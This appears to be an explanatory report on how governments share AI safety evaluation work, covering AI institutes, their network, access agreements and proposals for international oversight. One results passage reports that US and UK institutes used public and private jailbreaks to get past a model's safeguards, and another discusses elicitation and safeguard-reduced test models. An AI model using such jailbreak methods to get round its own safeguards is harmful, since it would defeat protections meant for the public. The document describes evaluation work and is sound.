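# Bilateral and multilateral cooperation on AI safety evaluation, and what nuclear, aviation and medicines regulation show about it

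## What governments share when they cooperate on testing

Governments that cooperate on AI safety evaluation share methods, results or the work of testing advanced AI systems. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. A handful of governments run public bodies, usually called AI institutes, that carry out these tests. Since 2024 these institutes have worked together, mostly in pairs and in one network of ten members.

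When a company sells the same product in many countries, each government answers to its own public for the product's safety. A government can test the product again, which takes time and money and makes the company repeat the process. Or it can trust someone else's test, which avoids the repetition but leaves the government exposed if the other tester was careless or gave in to pressure. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines have faced this choice for decades, and most of them have settled somewhere between the two.

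### The forms of cooperation

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration puts dummies in cars, crashes the cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards, as AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes. If a second country imports the same cars and has its own crash laboratory, the two governments can cooperate in six ways, listed here from the least commitment to the most.

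1. *Exchange of information.* The laboratories send each other their results, and each still crashes its own cars. A government gives up some secrecy, since the partner learns what its laboratory found, what it missed and perhaps some of the manufacturer's trade secrets.
2. *Common methods.* The laboratories agree on the speed, the wall and the dummy, so that their numbers mean the same thing. Each gives up the freedom to test in its own way, and one of them probably has to retire equipment it has already paid for. They can check whether the agreement works with a proficiency test, in which several laboratories test the same item and compare what they get.
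3. *Joint testing.* Engineers from both countries crash the car together and share the raw data. Each government gives up control of the timetable, and its engineers can no longer correct their mistakes in private. Where regulators examine a product together, share the work and then decide separately, the usual name is joint review.
4. *Reliance.* The importing country gives weight to the other's report and skips some of its own crashes, or all of them. It still makes the decision and answers for it. It gives up first-hand knowledge of the car.
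5. *Mutual recognition.* Each government formally accepts the other's test, inspection or certificate in place of its own, so a car that passes in one country passes in both. The government gives up its second look. Before agreeing to that, it will usually want a capability assessment, which is a check that the partner's regulator is competent, and a safeguard clause, which lets it refuse or suspend acceptance of a result.
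6. *A common binding standard.* Both countries write the same requirement into law, or leave the writing to an organisation they share. Neither can now raise, lower or update the requirement alone.

The big step is from reliance to mutual recognition. A government that relies on a partner's report can change its mind whenever it stops trusting the report. Under mutual recognition, it breaches the agreement if it rejects a product without grounds the agreement allows.

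Agreements also differ in how many governments take part. A bilateral agreement is between two governments or their regulators, and may or may not be binding. A small-group agreement is between a few selected governments. A multilateral system has rules or an organisation that many governments share, and others can join on stated terms. A bilateral agreement with strict obligations can be stronger than a multilateral system whose members only exchange reports. Verification, a separate concept, means checking that another party does what it has declared or promised, and it matters most between governments that do not trust each other.

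### What an AI evaluation consists of

AI evaluation is less settled than crash testing, but evaluators agree on more than an outsider might expect. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the common ground among the network's members, and most of it reads as a sequence of steps.

Evaluators first decide what they want to find out, such as whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw, or whether it keeps refusing a dangerous request when a user repeatedly rephrases it. They then choose relevant tasks and decide how much effort to put into getting the model to perform well. To measure its best possible performance, they rewrite prompts, adjust settings and build scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work through a task in stages. This process is called elicitation. To measure how the model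 performs in ordinary use, they reproduce those conditions instead. The choice can change the result considerably. If evaluators put little effort into elicitation, a low score is weak evidence that a determined user would also fail.

After the runs, evaluators read the model's transcripts, looking for faults in both the test and the model. They report each evaluation separately, with estimates of uncertainty and enough detail for others to repeat it. Reading the transcripts matters most with agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods checked only whether it had booked the right flight, but an agent can pass that check after making a serious mistake along the way. Kapoor said no standard process yet exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

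Two of the open questions that the AI Security Institute lists directly affect cooperation. Members agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the bare models inside them, but they have not settled how, so two institutes can follow the same principles and still build different tests. They also have not settled how much to publish. A full account of how an evaluator got a model to do something dangerous helps other evaluators, but also anyone who wants to do the same thing. Sharing information, the least demanding form of cooperation in the car example, therefore carries a risk for AI that it mostly lacks for cars.

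### Why access limits who can test

An institute that wants to test an AI model before its public release needs the developer to grant it pre-deployment access. Unlike a crash laboratory, which can buy the cars it tests, the institute cannot buy an unreleased model. Most developers of the leading models keep the weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) on their own servers even after release.

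An institute testing a model often needs a special version of it. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and the refusals can hide what it is able to do. Developers therefore frequently give the US institute, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The public cannot get these versions, and a foreign institute can get them only if the developer agrees and the developer's own government does not object.

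Open-weight models are the exception, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026, and the US institute then assessed it. Any other institute with the hardware and the staff could have done the same without asking Z.ai or the Chinese government.

A government institute needs permission to test a closed model, however skilled or well funded it is. Britain's institute has about eight times the budget of the American one, but in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until US officials had reviewed them, Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported.

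### The institutes and their network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, telling a parliamentary committee chair that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In October 2026 the British AI minister said AISI was testing the newest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

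The Biden administration set up the US institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its agreements and assessments from the first half of 2026 carry the name CAISI.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of national security risks (especially cyber, biological and chemical ones), and assessments of rival countries' systems. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A partner government that wants to compare test results with the centre is therefore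 dealing with an office that is also meant to resist some of the rules the partner might base on those results.

The centre is small and, at the end of 2026, unsettled. AP reported in November that it had $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and that it had stopped publishing its research. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two officials there. Critics told AP that the centre's findings could be altered or toned down to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more influence and money. Both could be right. A foreign regulator deciding how much to rely on the centre's results would want to know who can change them before they are released.

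The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and began work in 2024 with the task of supervising the EU's AI Act. It tests models to enforce that law, whereas the British and American institutes test them to inform their governments and the developers. Neither institute can order a company to do anything.

All three belong to the network. It builds on a statement of intent that governments released at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The members founded it that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and Kenya, the only African member. China, home to Z.ai and several other leading developers of open-weight models, is not a member.

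At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members of the global AI safety network renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, linked the new name to a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The members now describe their work as the science of measurement, which is easier for ten governments to agree on than how dangerous AI is or what to do about it. They still have their own aims, however. NIST (2026) said that the US centre would use the network's discussions to advocate for American interests as well as for good measurement.

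In terms of the car example, the network has reached information exchange and the beginnings of common methods, and its members have run some joint tests. It has no mutual recognition or binding standard, and members can ignore the consensus if they dislike it.

### The legal basis of access

Government institutes in Britain and the United States test unreleased models with the developers' permission. Britain's AISI works under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The US centre announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, for a total of five developers according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.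 By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

The centre's legal basis was little stronger than that of the agreements. It had no permanent legal standing in May 2026, and bills to give it one had not passed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. This helps explain how an administration could rename and redirect it so easily.

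On 2 June 2026, President Trump added a second voluntary channel alongside these agreements with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a framework under which developers can offer the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of cyber capability. The order states that this part of it does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

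Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outsider to catch errors. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. For foreign governments, the secrecy of the benchmark is probably the bigger obstacle, because their institutes cannot adopt a method they are not allowed to see.

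The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies build into their products) since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from developers. If the documents do not settle whether a developer complies, or if the Commission suspects a risk on a European scale, it can conduct its own evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Act governs models that developers place on the EU market, so the Commission's authority over a model still inside an American laboratory is much less certain than its authority over one already on sale in Europe.

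There are three competing views on who should cooperate with whom. Supporters of bilateral agreements think that two governments that already trust each other's testers should begin, and that others can join once the arrangement works. Supporters of a multilateral system argue that AI models cross every border, so they need shared rules, or a "single set of global principles and standards", in the words of the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. Supporters of national control first want each government to build its own capacity to test, and to decide for itself what leaves the country, before it commits to working with others. The best known of them, President Trump, has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", as Business Standard reported.

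## The case for agreements between two governments

Britain's AI institute could try to agree on shared testing with all nine other members of the network at once, or it could start with one of them.

### Why two governments pair up

The simplest argument for an agreement between two governments is that fewer people can block it. Two institutes that want to test the same model have to agree on what to test for, how much effort to put into elicitation, who may read the transcripts and how much to publish. Almost all of these questions will interest a lawyer or a minister in each country, and ten governments negotiating together can move only as fast as the slowest. The advantage disappears if every pair of governments signs its own agreement, because ten governments would then need 45 agreements.

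Secrecy is probably a stronger reason. Test results can also serve as instructions for misuse, and every partner who receives them could leak them. If each partner independently has a 5 per cent chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance of a leak is 5 per cent with one partner and about 37 per cent with nine. An institute with a single partner can also inspect how that partner stores its files.

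One government may have access or skills that the other lacks. Anthropic let the British institute test the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. The British testers then shared their results with the US institute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model puts the firm on a collision*. The US institute did not announce its own agreement with Anthropic until August, so for a while the American government was learning about an American model from the British. By December the Americans had more to offer in return. When the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1, specialists from the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency read the transcripts of the American cyber tests (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

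Two governments can also move quickly. A treaty usually goes through foreign ministries and often a parliament, whereas two agencies can sign a memorandum directly with each other. Legal scholars such as Anne-Marie Slaughter and Kal Raustiala call such direct links transgovernmental networks. The American and British governments set up their institutes a day apart in November 2023 and signed a memorandum five months later. The memorandum was easier to sign quickly because it didn't oblige either side to do anything. It took effect immediately, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, because both governments wanted an approach that could keep pace with the technology. The pair had published its first test results by the end of November 2024, the month the wider network began.

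The first governments to cooperate also gain influence, because latecomers will usually find it easier to copy a working method than to invent one. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, told TIME that she saw the two countries as "the real driving force in what will become a network of institutes eventually". Copying had already begun between the two. The American institute adapted its cyber and machine-learning tests to run on Inspect, evaluation software that the British institute had built, and used the British list of cyber skills to explain what its own tasks measured. Other governments may be less pleased to inherit methods they had no part in choosing.

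### When separate terms are worth the trouble

The political scientists Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, examine when separate bilateral agreements work better than a single multilateral one. In their account, a founder is a government that wants others to join an arrangement and must offer each of them enough to make joining worthwhile. A multilateral agreement gives every member the same terms, which must be good enough for the most reluctant member, so the keener ones get more than they needed. Thompson and Verdier call this excess the "member surplus". Separate agreements avoid it because the founder can offer each partner just enough, but they add the transaction costs of negotiating, drafting and policing each agreement individually.

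A made-up example illustrates the trade-off between the two costs. A founder wants five partners, who would need incentives worth 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 to join. Each negotiation costs 5.

- One agreement for all must offer 8 to everyone. That is 40, plus one negotiation, for a total of 45.
- Five separate agreements cost 15 in incentives and 25 in negotiations, for a total of 40.
- One agreement that offers 3 to each of the four easier partners, and a separate one for the fifth, costs 20 in incentives and 10 in negotiations, for a total of 30.

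The founder could also leave out the fifth partner, which would bring the total down to 17. When the member surplus is high, Thompson and Verdier predict separate agreements if negotiating is easy and a mixture if it is difficult. They expect founders to exclude the most governments in the second case.

Foreign investment is a field that relies on agreements between two governments. Negotiators start from a standard text, which makes bargaining easier. Monitoring also takes little effort, because a company notices at once if the host government breaks the terms. AI institutes could easily reuse a memorandum as their standard text, but they would find monitoring harder, since an institute may never learn that its partner held back a result.

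Bilateral agreements have another problem when the founder can't tell what joining really costs each partner. Every partner then has a reason to claim the highest cost, so the founder ends up paying all of them the top price and still has to negotiate with each one separately. The founder therefore has reason to choose a partner whose circumstances it already knows well, and not to rely much on bilateral agreements beyond that.

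AI testing seems to have high costs of both kinds. Governments differ widely in what they could contribute, a dangerous AI model can harm people far from where its developer built it, and secrecy makes every agreement hard to police. Thompson and Verdier's reasoning therefore favours combining bilateral agreements for the demanding work with a looser, wider arrangement around them. Verdier had already argued from the nuclear case, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, that bilateral diplomacy can be an efficient part of a multilateral system. The model fits the existing AI pairs only loosely, because it describes a founder who pays others to do something they would rather not do, and neither the British nor the American government needed much persuading in 2024. It is probably more useful for understanding what happens when a pair approaches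 governments that do need persuading.

Another argument concerns the order in which governments join. If ten of them write the rules together, the least willing can hold out for weak ones. Two keen governments can instead write strict rules and then invite a third, which can accept them or stay out. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, call this "sequential construction" and argue that an organisation gets deeper cooperation by admitting members one after another, according to their preferences, than by starting with everyone. They tested the idea on the history of the European Union and on twenty environmental agreements. It supports starting with a few governments, but only if they later admit others.

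Bilateral agreements may never become multilateral, and that isn't always a failure. About 2,000 bilateral treaties keep countries from taxing the same income twice, according to *The Political Economy of Bilateralism and Multilateralism*, while trade in goods has had a multilateral agreement for decades. Thompson and Verdier cite research on the tax treaties which found that bargaining between two countries works well for this purpose as long as the deal does not affect third countries. An AI agreement that only produces test results probably meets that condition, but an agreement about which countries receive a new model first would not.

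### What Britain and the United States promised

Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed the memorandum in Washington on 1 April 2024, following commitments made at the Bletchley Park summit the previous November, as Reuters' *US, Britain announce partnership on AI safety, testing* (2024) reported. The official summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), lists five things that the institutes intended to do:

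- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and processes
- carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model
- work together on technical research
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information across all their activities, within the limits of national law and of contracts

The agreement uses the verb "intend" throughout, and for staff exchanges the institutes intended only to explore the idea. The mention of contracts could matter a great deal, because a contract between a developer and one institute can stop that institute from telling the other what it found.

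UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* said that the two institutes would share access to models, which the official summary does not list. When models are closed, that access would be more useful to a partner than anything the summary does list.

Both governments also promised to make similar arrangements with other countries. In *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, Donelan (2024) told Parliament that the partnership would be a basis for wider cooperation and that the institutes would work on international testing standards. Supporters of a multilateral system could have agreed with most of these plans.

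### What they published

In late 2024 the institutes published two joint tests, one of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and one of o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. Both models are long out of date, so the results matter mainly as a record of how the institutes worked together.

Each institute ran its own tests, but they shared a basic design for testing models as agents. The testers' software sends the model a task, a list of tools and a record of its actions so far. The model proposes an action, and the software carries it out inside a sealed virtual computer and includes the result in the next message. This repeats until the model finishes or runs out of steps. The institutes also used several of the same public models for comparison and worked together on methods and on how to interpret the findings.

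Most of the cyber tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model had to break into a system and find a hidden string of characters. In the cyber scores below, a challenge counts as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. For each percentage, the best comparison model's score is in brackets.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, US: 40 public challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
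| Cyber, UK: tasks for a technical non-expert | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Cyber, UK: tasks for an apprentice | 36% (29%) | 46% or 36% (46%) |
| AI development, US: 9 machine-learning tasks | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering, UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning, UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |
| Biology, US: 1,166 multiple-choice questions in 5 sets | Below human experts on 3 sets | Below human experts on 4 sets |
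| Biology, UK | Not published | Not published |
| Safeguards, US and UK | Both got past them | Not included |

The British cyber suite had 47 tasks. The institute and outside experts had written 32 of them privately, so the model couldn't have seen the answers to those in training. On the machine-learning tasks, a score of 0 per cent meant no improvement on the starting program, and 100 per cent meant matching the best human result.

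Many of the differences are too small to mean much. Claude solved one fewer challenge than the best comparison model in the American cyber tests, and was ahead by one task out of 14 in the British apprentice tasks. The report on o1 also gives two figures for the model's score on the apprentice tasks, 46 per cent in the summary and 36 per cent in the main text, so a regulator would have to ask which is correct before relying on either.

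Having two testers helped most clearly in the tests of Claude's safeguards. The American institute tried publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse), while the British institute used both public and private ones. Both could usually get past the version of the safeguards they tested, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Because the two teams used partly different attacks, their shared finding is much better evidence than one team's result would be.

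American and British tests of o1's cyber skills gave different results. On the American challenges, o1 was clearly ahead of other models and solved three that no other model had solved, all of them in cryptography. On the British tasks, it matched Claude or did slightly worse, and the British testers found that the difference was within the margin of error in most skill areas. A government that had seen only the American results would have thought o1 a bigger advance than a government that had seen only the British results.

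"Joint" overstates how closely the US and UK AI Safety Institutes worked together on these tests. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) put the word in quotation marks and called the testing parallel, and the institutes themselves described "separate but complementary tests". Each institute ran its own tests and then compared findings with the other. This is closer cooperation than exchanging information, but not as close as running the same tests together.

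The institutes did more than they had promised in one respect. The memorandum mentioned one test of a publicly available model, but they completed two tests of unreleased models and gave the developers their first findings before release. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms the joint testing of Claude and adds that METR, a private evaluator, assessed the model separately.

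In their report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the findings as a sign that the model was safe or suitable for release. The institutes had only a short time with the model, and users with more time would probably find better ways to use it and to get round its safeguards. The version of o1 they received also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, which they could only partly fix. Even when two institutes work together, the developer decides how long they can test a model and which version they receive.

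The British institute withheld its biology findings both times. This fits the argument from secrecy, which is that two governments can share findings neither would publish. The secrecy also means that outsiders can't tell whether the Americans saw the findings, or judge how well the most sensitive part of the partnership worked.

### Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada announced a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will collaborate on security standards, share more information, and hold regular exchanges on what the newest models can do and how to evaluate them. They can send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

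Under the part on standards, Britain and Canada will work on "interoperable standards to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". The published summary of the US–UK memorandum has no such clause. The clause is a small step towards mutual recognition, because it concerns security practices and neither government has agreed to accept the other's evaluation of a model. Mutual recognition would first require interoperable standards, since Canada could hardly accept a British result without knowing what the British had measured.

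The testing plans are more tentative. Britain and Canada are "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Britain and the United States used much the same language about staff in April 2024. The Cabinet Office gave no example of a model that the British and Canadian institutes had tested together.

### Whether pairs just follow alliances

A sceptic could say that the theory is irrelevant because these governments would have signed something about AI whatever its merits. They are old allies with a habit of signing agreements together. Raimondo and Donelan both invoked the "special relationship" when they announced their memorandum, and the Cabinet Office called Britain and Canada close allies. *Bilateralism, Multilateralism, and the Architecture of International Law* (2008) found that governments generally often choose between bilateral and multilateral treaties by political or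 bureaucratic instinct, with little thought about how well either would work.

The sceptic is largely right about which governments pair up. But an alliance also supplies much of what makes joint testing easier, such as staff with security clearances, secure channels, and long experience of how the other side behaves. On Thompson and Verdier's account, separate agreements work best under these conditions, because negotiating is easier and partners have less to hide. A government that turns to an ally out of habit may therefore well end up with the partner it would have chosen after careful thought.

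Alliances don't fully determine whether governments cooperate. The United States and China are rivals, but in September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. That same month, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute, even though Britain is an ally.

The objection does limit what anyone can conclude from the record so far. The US–UK tests show that two friendly governments with capable institutes can produce useful work within a year, but they are much weaker evidence about a pair without that history. Kenya, for example, belongs to the network but not to the Five Eyes, so for a similar agreement, it and Britain would first have to set up the clearances and secure channels that Canada already has.

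## The case for a multilateral system

Most governments have no institute that can test an advanced AI model, so others have little reason to offer them a bilateral agreement. Supporters of a multilateral system want rules and results that these governments can share too. Several arguments for such a system apply equally to Britain and Canada, which already have institutes and partners.

### Why two governments may be too few

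An AI model can do harm a long way from the people who built and tested it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that people can use many models online from anywhere, that a phishing campaign can target any country, and that someone could release a biological agent far from where AI helped to design it. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in September 2026 that effective safeguards will need international cooperation because the risks cross borders (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

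Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to dangerous AI capabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that delaying a model for a month to fix a dangerous flaw would cost the developer's home country 10 and prevent expected harm of 60, divided equally among 20 countries. The home country would save itself only 3, so it would have no selfish reason to insist on the delay. Two countries sharing the cost would save 6 between them, which is still too little. At least four would have to share it before their combined savings, now 12, exceeded the cost. In reality the home country may suffer more than an equal share of the harm, but two countries acting together will still tend to do too little as long as much of the harm falls on other countries.

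Developers could also choose the country with the weakest rules. Trager and colleagues expect country-by-country regulation to leave some places with inadequate rules and the rest with rules that don't fit together. Mass relocation seems unlikely, because a leading developer can't easily move its data centres and staff. Governments are more likely to weaken their own rules for fear of falling behind. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that opponents of AI regulation were already citing national competitiveness.

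Bilateral agreements also leave out governments without an institute, which have no test results to trade and no say in the methods, although their citizens use the same models. According to AMC Insights (2026), published by Uppsala University, countries that don't build leading AI systems can either adopt foreign systems and depend on the states that control them, or limit adoption and risk falling behind. A bilateral agreement doesn't remove this dependence. When Britain regained early access to American models in October 2026, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Bloomberg that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as NDTV Profit reported.

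Finally, under a single multilateral agreement, each government would have to join only once. If each of *n* governments instead signed a bilateral agreement with every other, they would need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements, because each government has *n* − 1 partners and each agreement covers two governments. Ten governments would need the 45 agreements mentioned earlier, and the 193 members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, would need 18,528.

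The figure of 18,528 overstates the problem, since two governments that can't test models have little to agree on. If five of the 193 governments did all the testing, they would need 950 agreements, 10 among themselves and 940 with everyone else. Revising these whenever the testers changed their methods would still be a lot of work, and the other 188 governments would depend on those five.

### What an international body could do

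A "global AI body" can mean anything from a panel of scientists to a force of inspectors. Ho and colleagues, who included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and universities, tried to make the idea more precise by listing eight functions it could serve. Four concern science and technology: safety research, building consensus on risks and opportunities, developing advanced AI, and giving more people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping governments apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power. They grouped most of these functions into four possible institutions.

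| Institution | Main work | Existing models for it | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Building expert consensus on risks and opportunities | The UN's climate panel, the IPCC | Little research to draw on, political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Setting standards, helping governments apply them, possibly monitoring compliance | ICAO, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Slow standard-setting, persuading governments to join |
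| Frontier AI Collaborative | Developing or acquiring advanced AI and widening access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Spreading dangerous technology |
| AI Safety Project | Large-scale research on making AI safe | The physics laboratory CERN | Getting access to models, drawing researchers away from developers |

Several of these bodies could share the work of evaluation. Researchers in the Safety Project could develop the tests, the Governance Organization could decide which ones count, and the Commission could explain what the results mean. Ho and colleagues list audits and evaluations mainly under monitoring compliance. In the least intrusive form of monitoring, governments report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A more intrusive option is for an organisation to check whether each country has adopted suitable rules and sometimes whether it enforces them.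 The most intrusive is for inspectors to visit large data centres. It is harder to get governments to agree to more intrusive monitoring.

The UN has since set up something close to the first institution. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on safety and the loss of human control on 21 September 2026, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, encouraged AI developers and safety institutes to engage with the panel. A panel like this can help governments agree on the dangers, but a government deciding whether to allow a particular model would still need someone to test it.

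### Certifying governments instead of companies

Trager and colleagues worked out one version of the second institution in detail. They call it the International AI Organization (IAIO), and its distinctive feature is that it certifies governments and leaves the companies to them. It covers civilian AI only, because they expect military agreements to be slower and harder. The system would work like this:

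1. Governments agree on minimum standards for AI that could threaten public safety.
2. Each government writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator supervises the companies.
3. The IAIO checks whether the country's rules and supervision meet the standards. If they do, it certifies the country.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
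5. They can also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs for AI to uncertified countries.

A government might agree to the standards but not impose the import ban, because a ban annoys trading partners and raises prices at home. Each government would prefer to leave enforcement to others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, after a period of notice. A country that kept buying from uncertified suppliers would lose its own certificate, and the others would have to stop buying from it. A government could then safely stop enforcing only if a large group of others stopped too.

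Leaving company inspections to national regulators also addresses a major worry of governments with leading AI companies, that foreign inspectors could steal the technology. The international inspectors mostly examine the national regulator, which can act quickly when a company breaks the rules. A country that can't afford to run its own supervision could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf, which would probably help Kenya more than a seat at a meeting.

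The IAIO would in effect assess each regulator's capability once for all members, so they would not need hundreds of separate assessments. It would not run the model tests itself, so the quality of testing would still depend on institutes with very different budgets. The import ban looks harder to operate. A customs officer can see where a car comes from, but will struggle to tell which AI model helped to design its brakes. The ban would be easier to apply to AI services sold directly to customers, because the buyer usually knows the supplier.

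### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Some later proposals would give an international system more power over AI development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier ideas and recommends a treaty that sets a threshold for the computing power used to train a model. Above that threshold, developers would face audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The existing network could be a starting point, but its members would need much stronger legal powers.

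The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Its supporters included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and the former Irish president Mary Robinson, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*. Semafor thought the United States and China were unlikely to slow down to put such limits into practice. A ban also needs a test for whether a model has violated it, so the campaign would depend on governments accepting one another's evaluations.

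AMC Insights proposes an approach closer to that of the Frontier AI Collaborative. Mid-sized economies would pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models together, which they could then test without permission from the United States or China. But this would be by far the most expensive way to get pre-deployment access, and it would not reveal what American or Chinese developers had built.

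### What governments asked for in 2026

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations. Twenty-two political leaders supported it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The supporters came from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also endorsed it. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, which included only half of the ten members of the institutes' network.

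The signatories had three requests, which Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes at length:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
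- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

The word "mandatory" goes well beyond the voluntary agreements under which the British and American institutes test models, but "explore" is much weaker. The Call is not binding, and its signatories did not create an agency or say which capabilities would trigger a meeting. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the request for coordination but said the urgency required practical solutions.

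That September, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a more specific institution, a body for "technology stability", as CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reported. His model is the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened a meeting of ministers on 18 September to discuss AI safety. The Cabinet Office described the ministers as "like-minded", while Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* described them as G20 ministers. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the two descriptions suggest different groups of countries.

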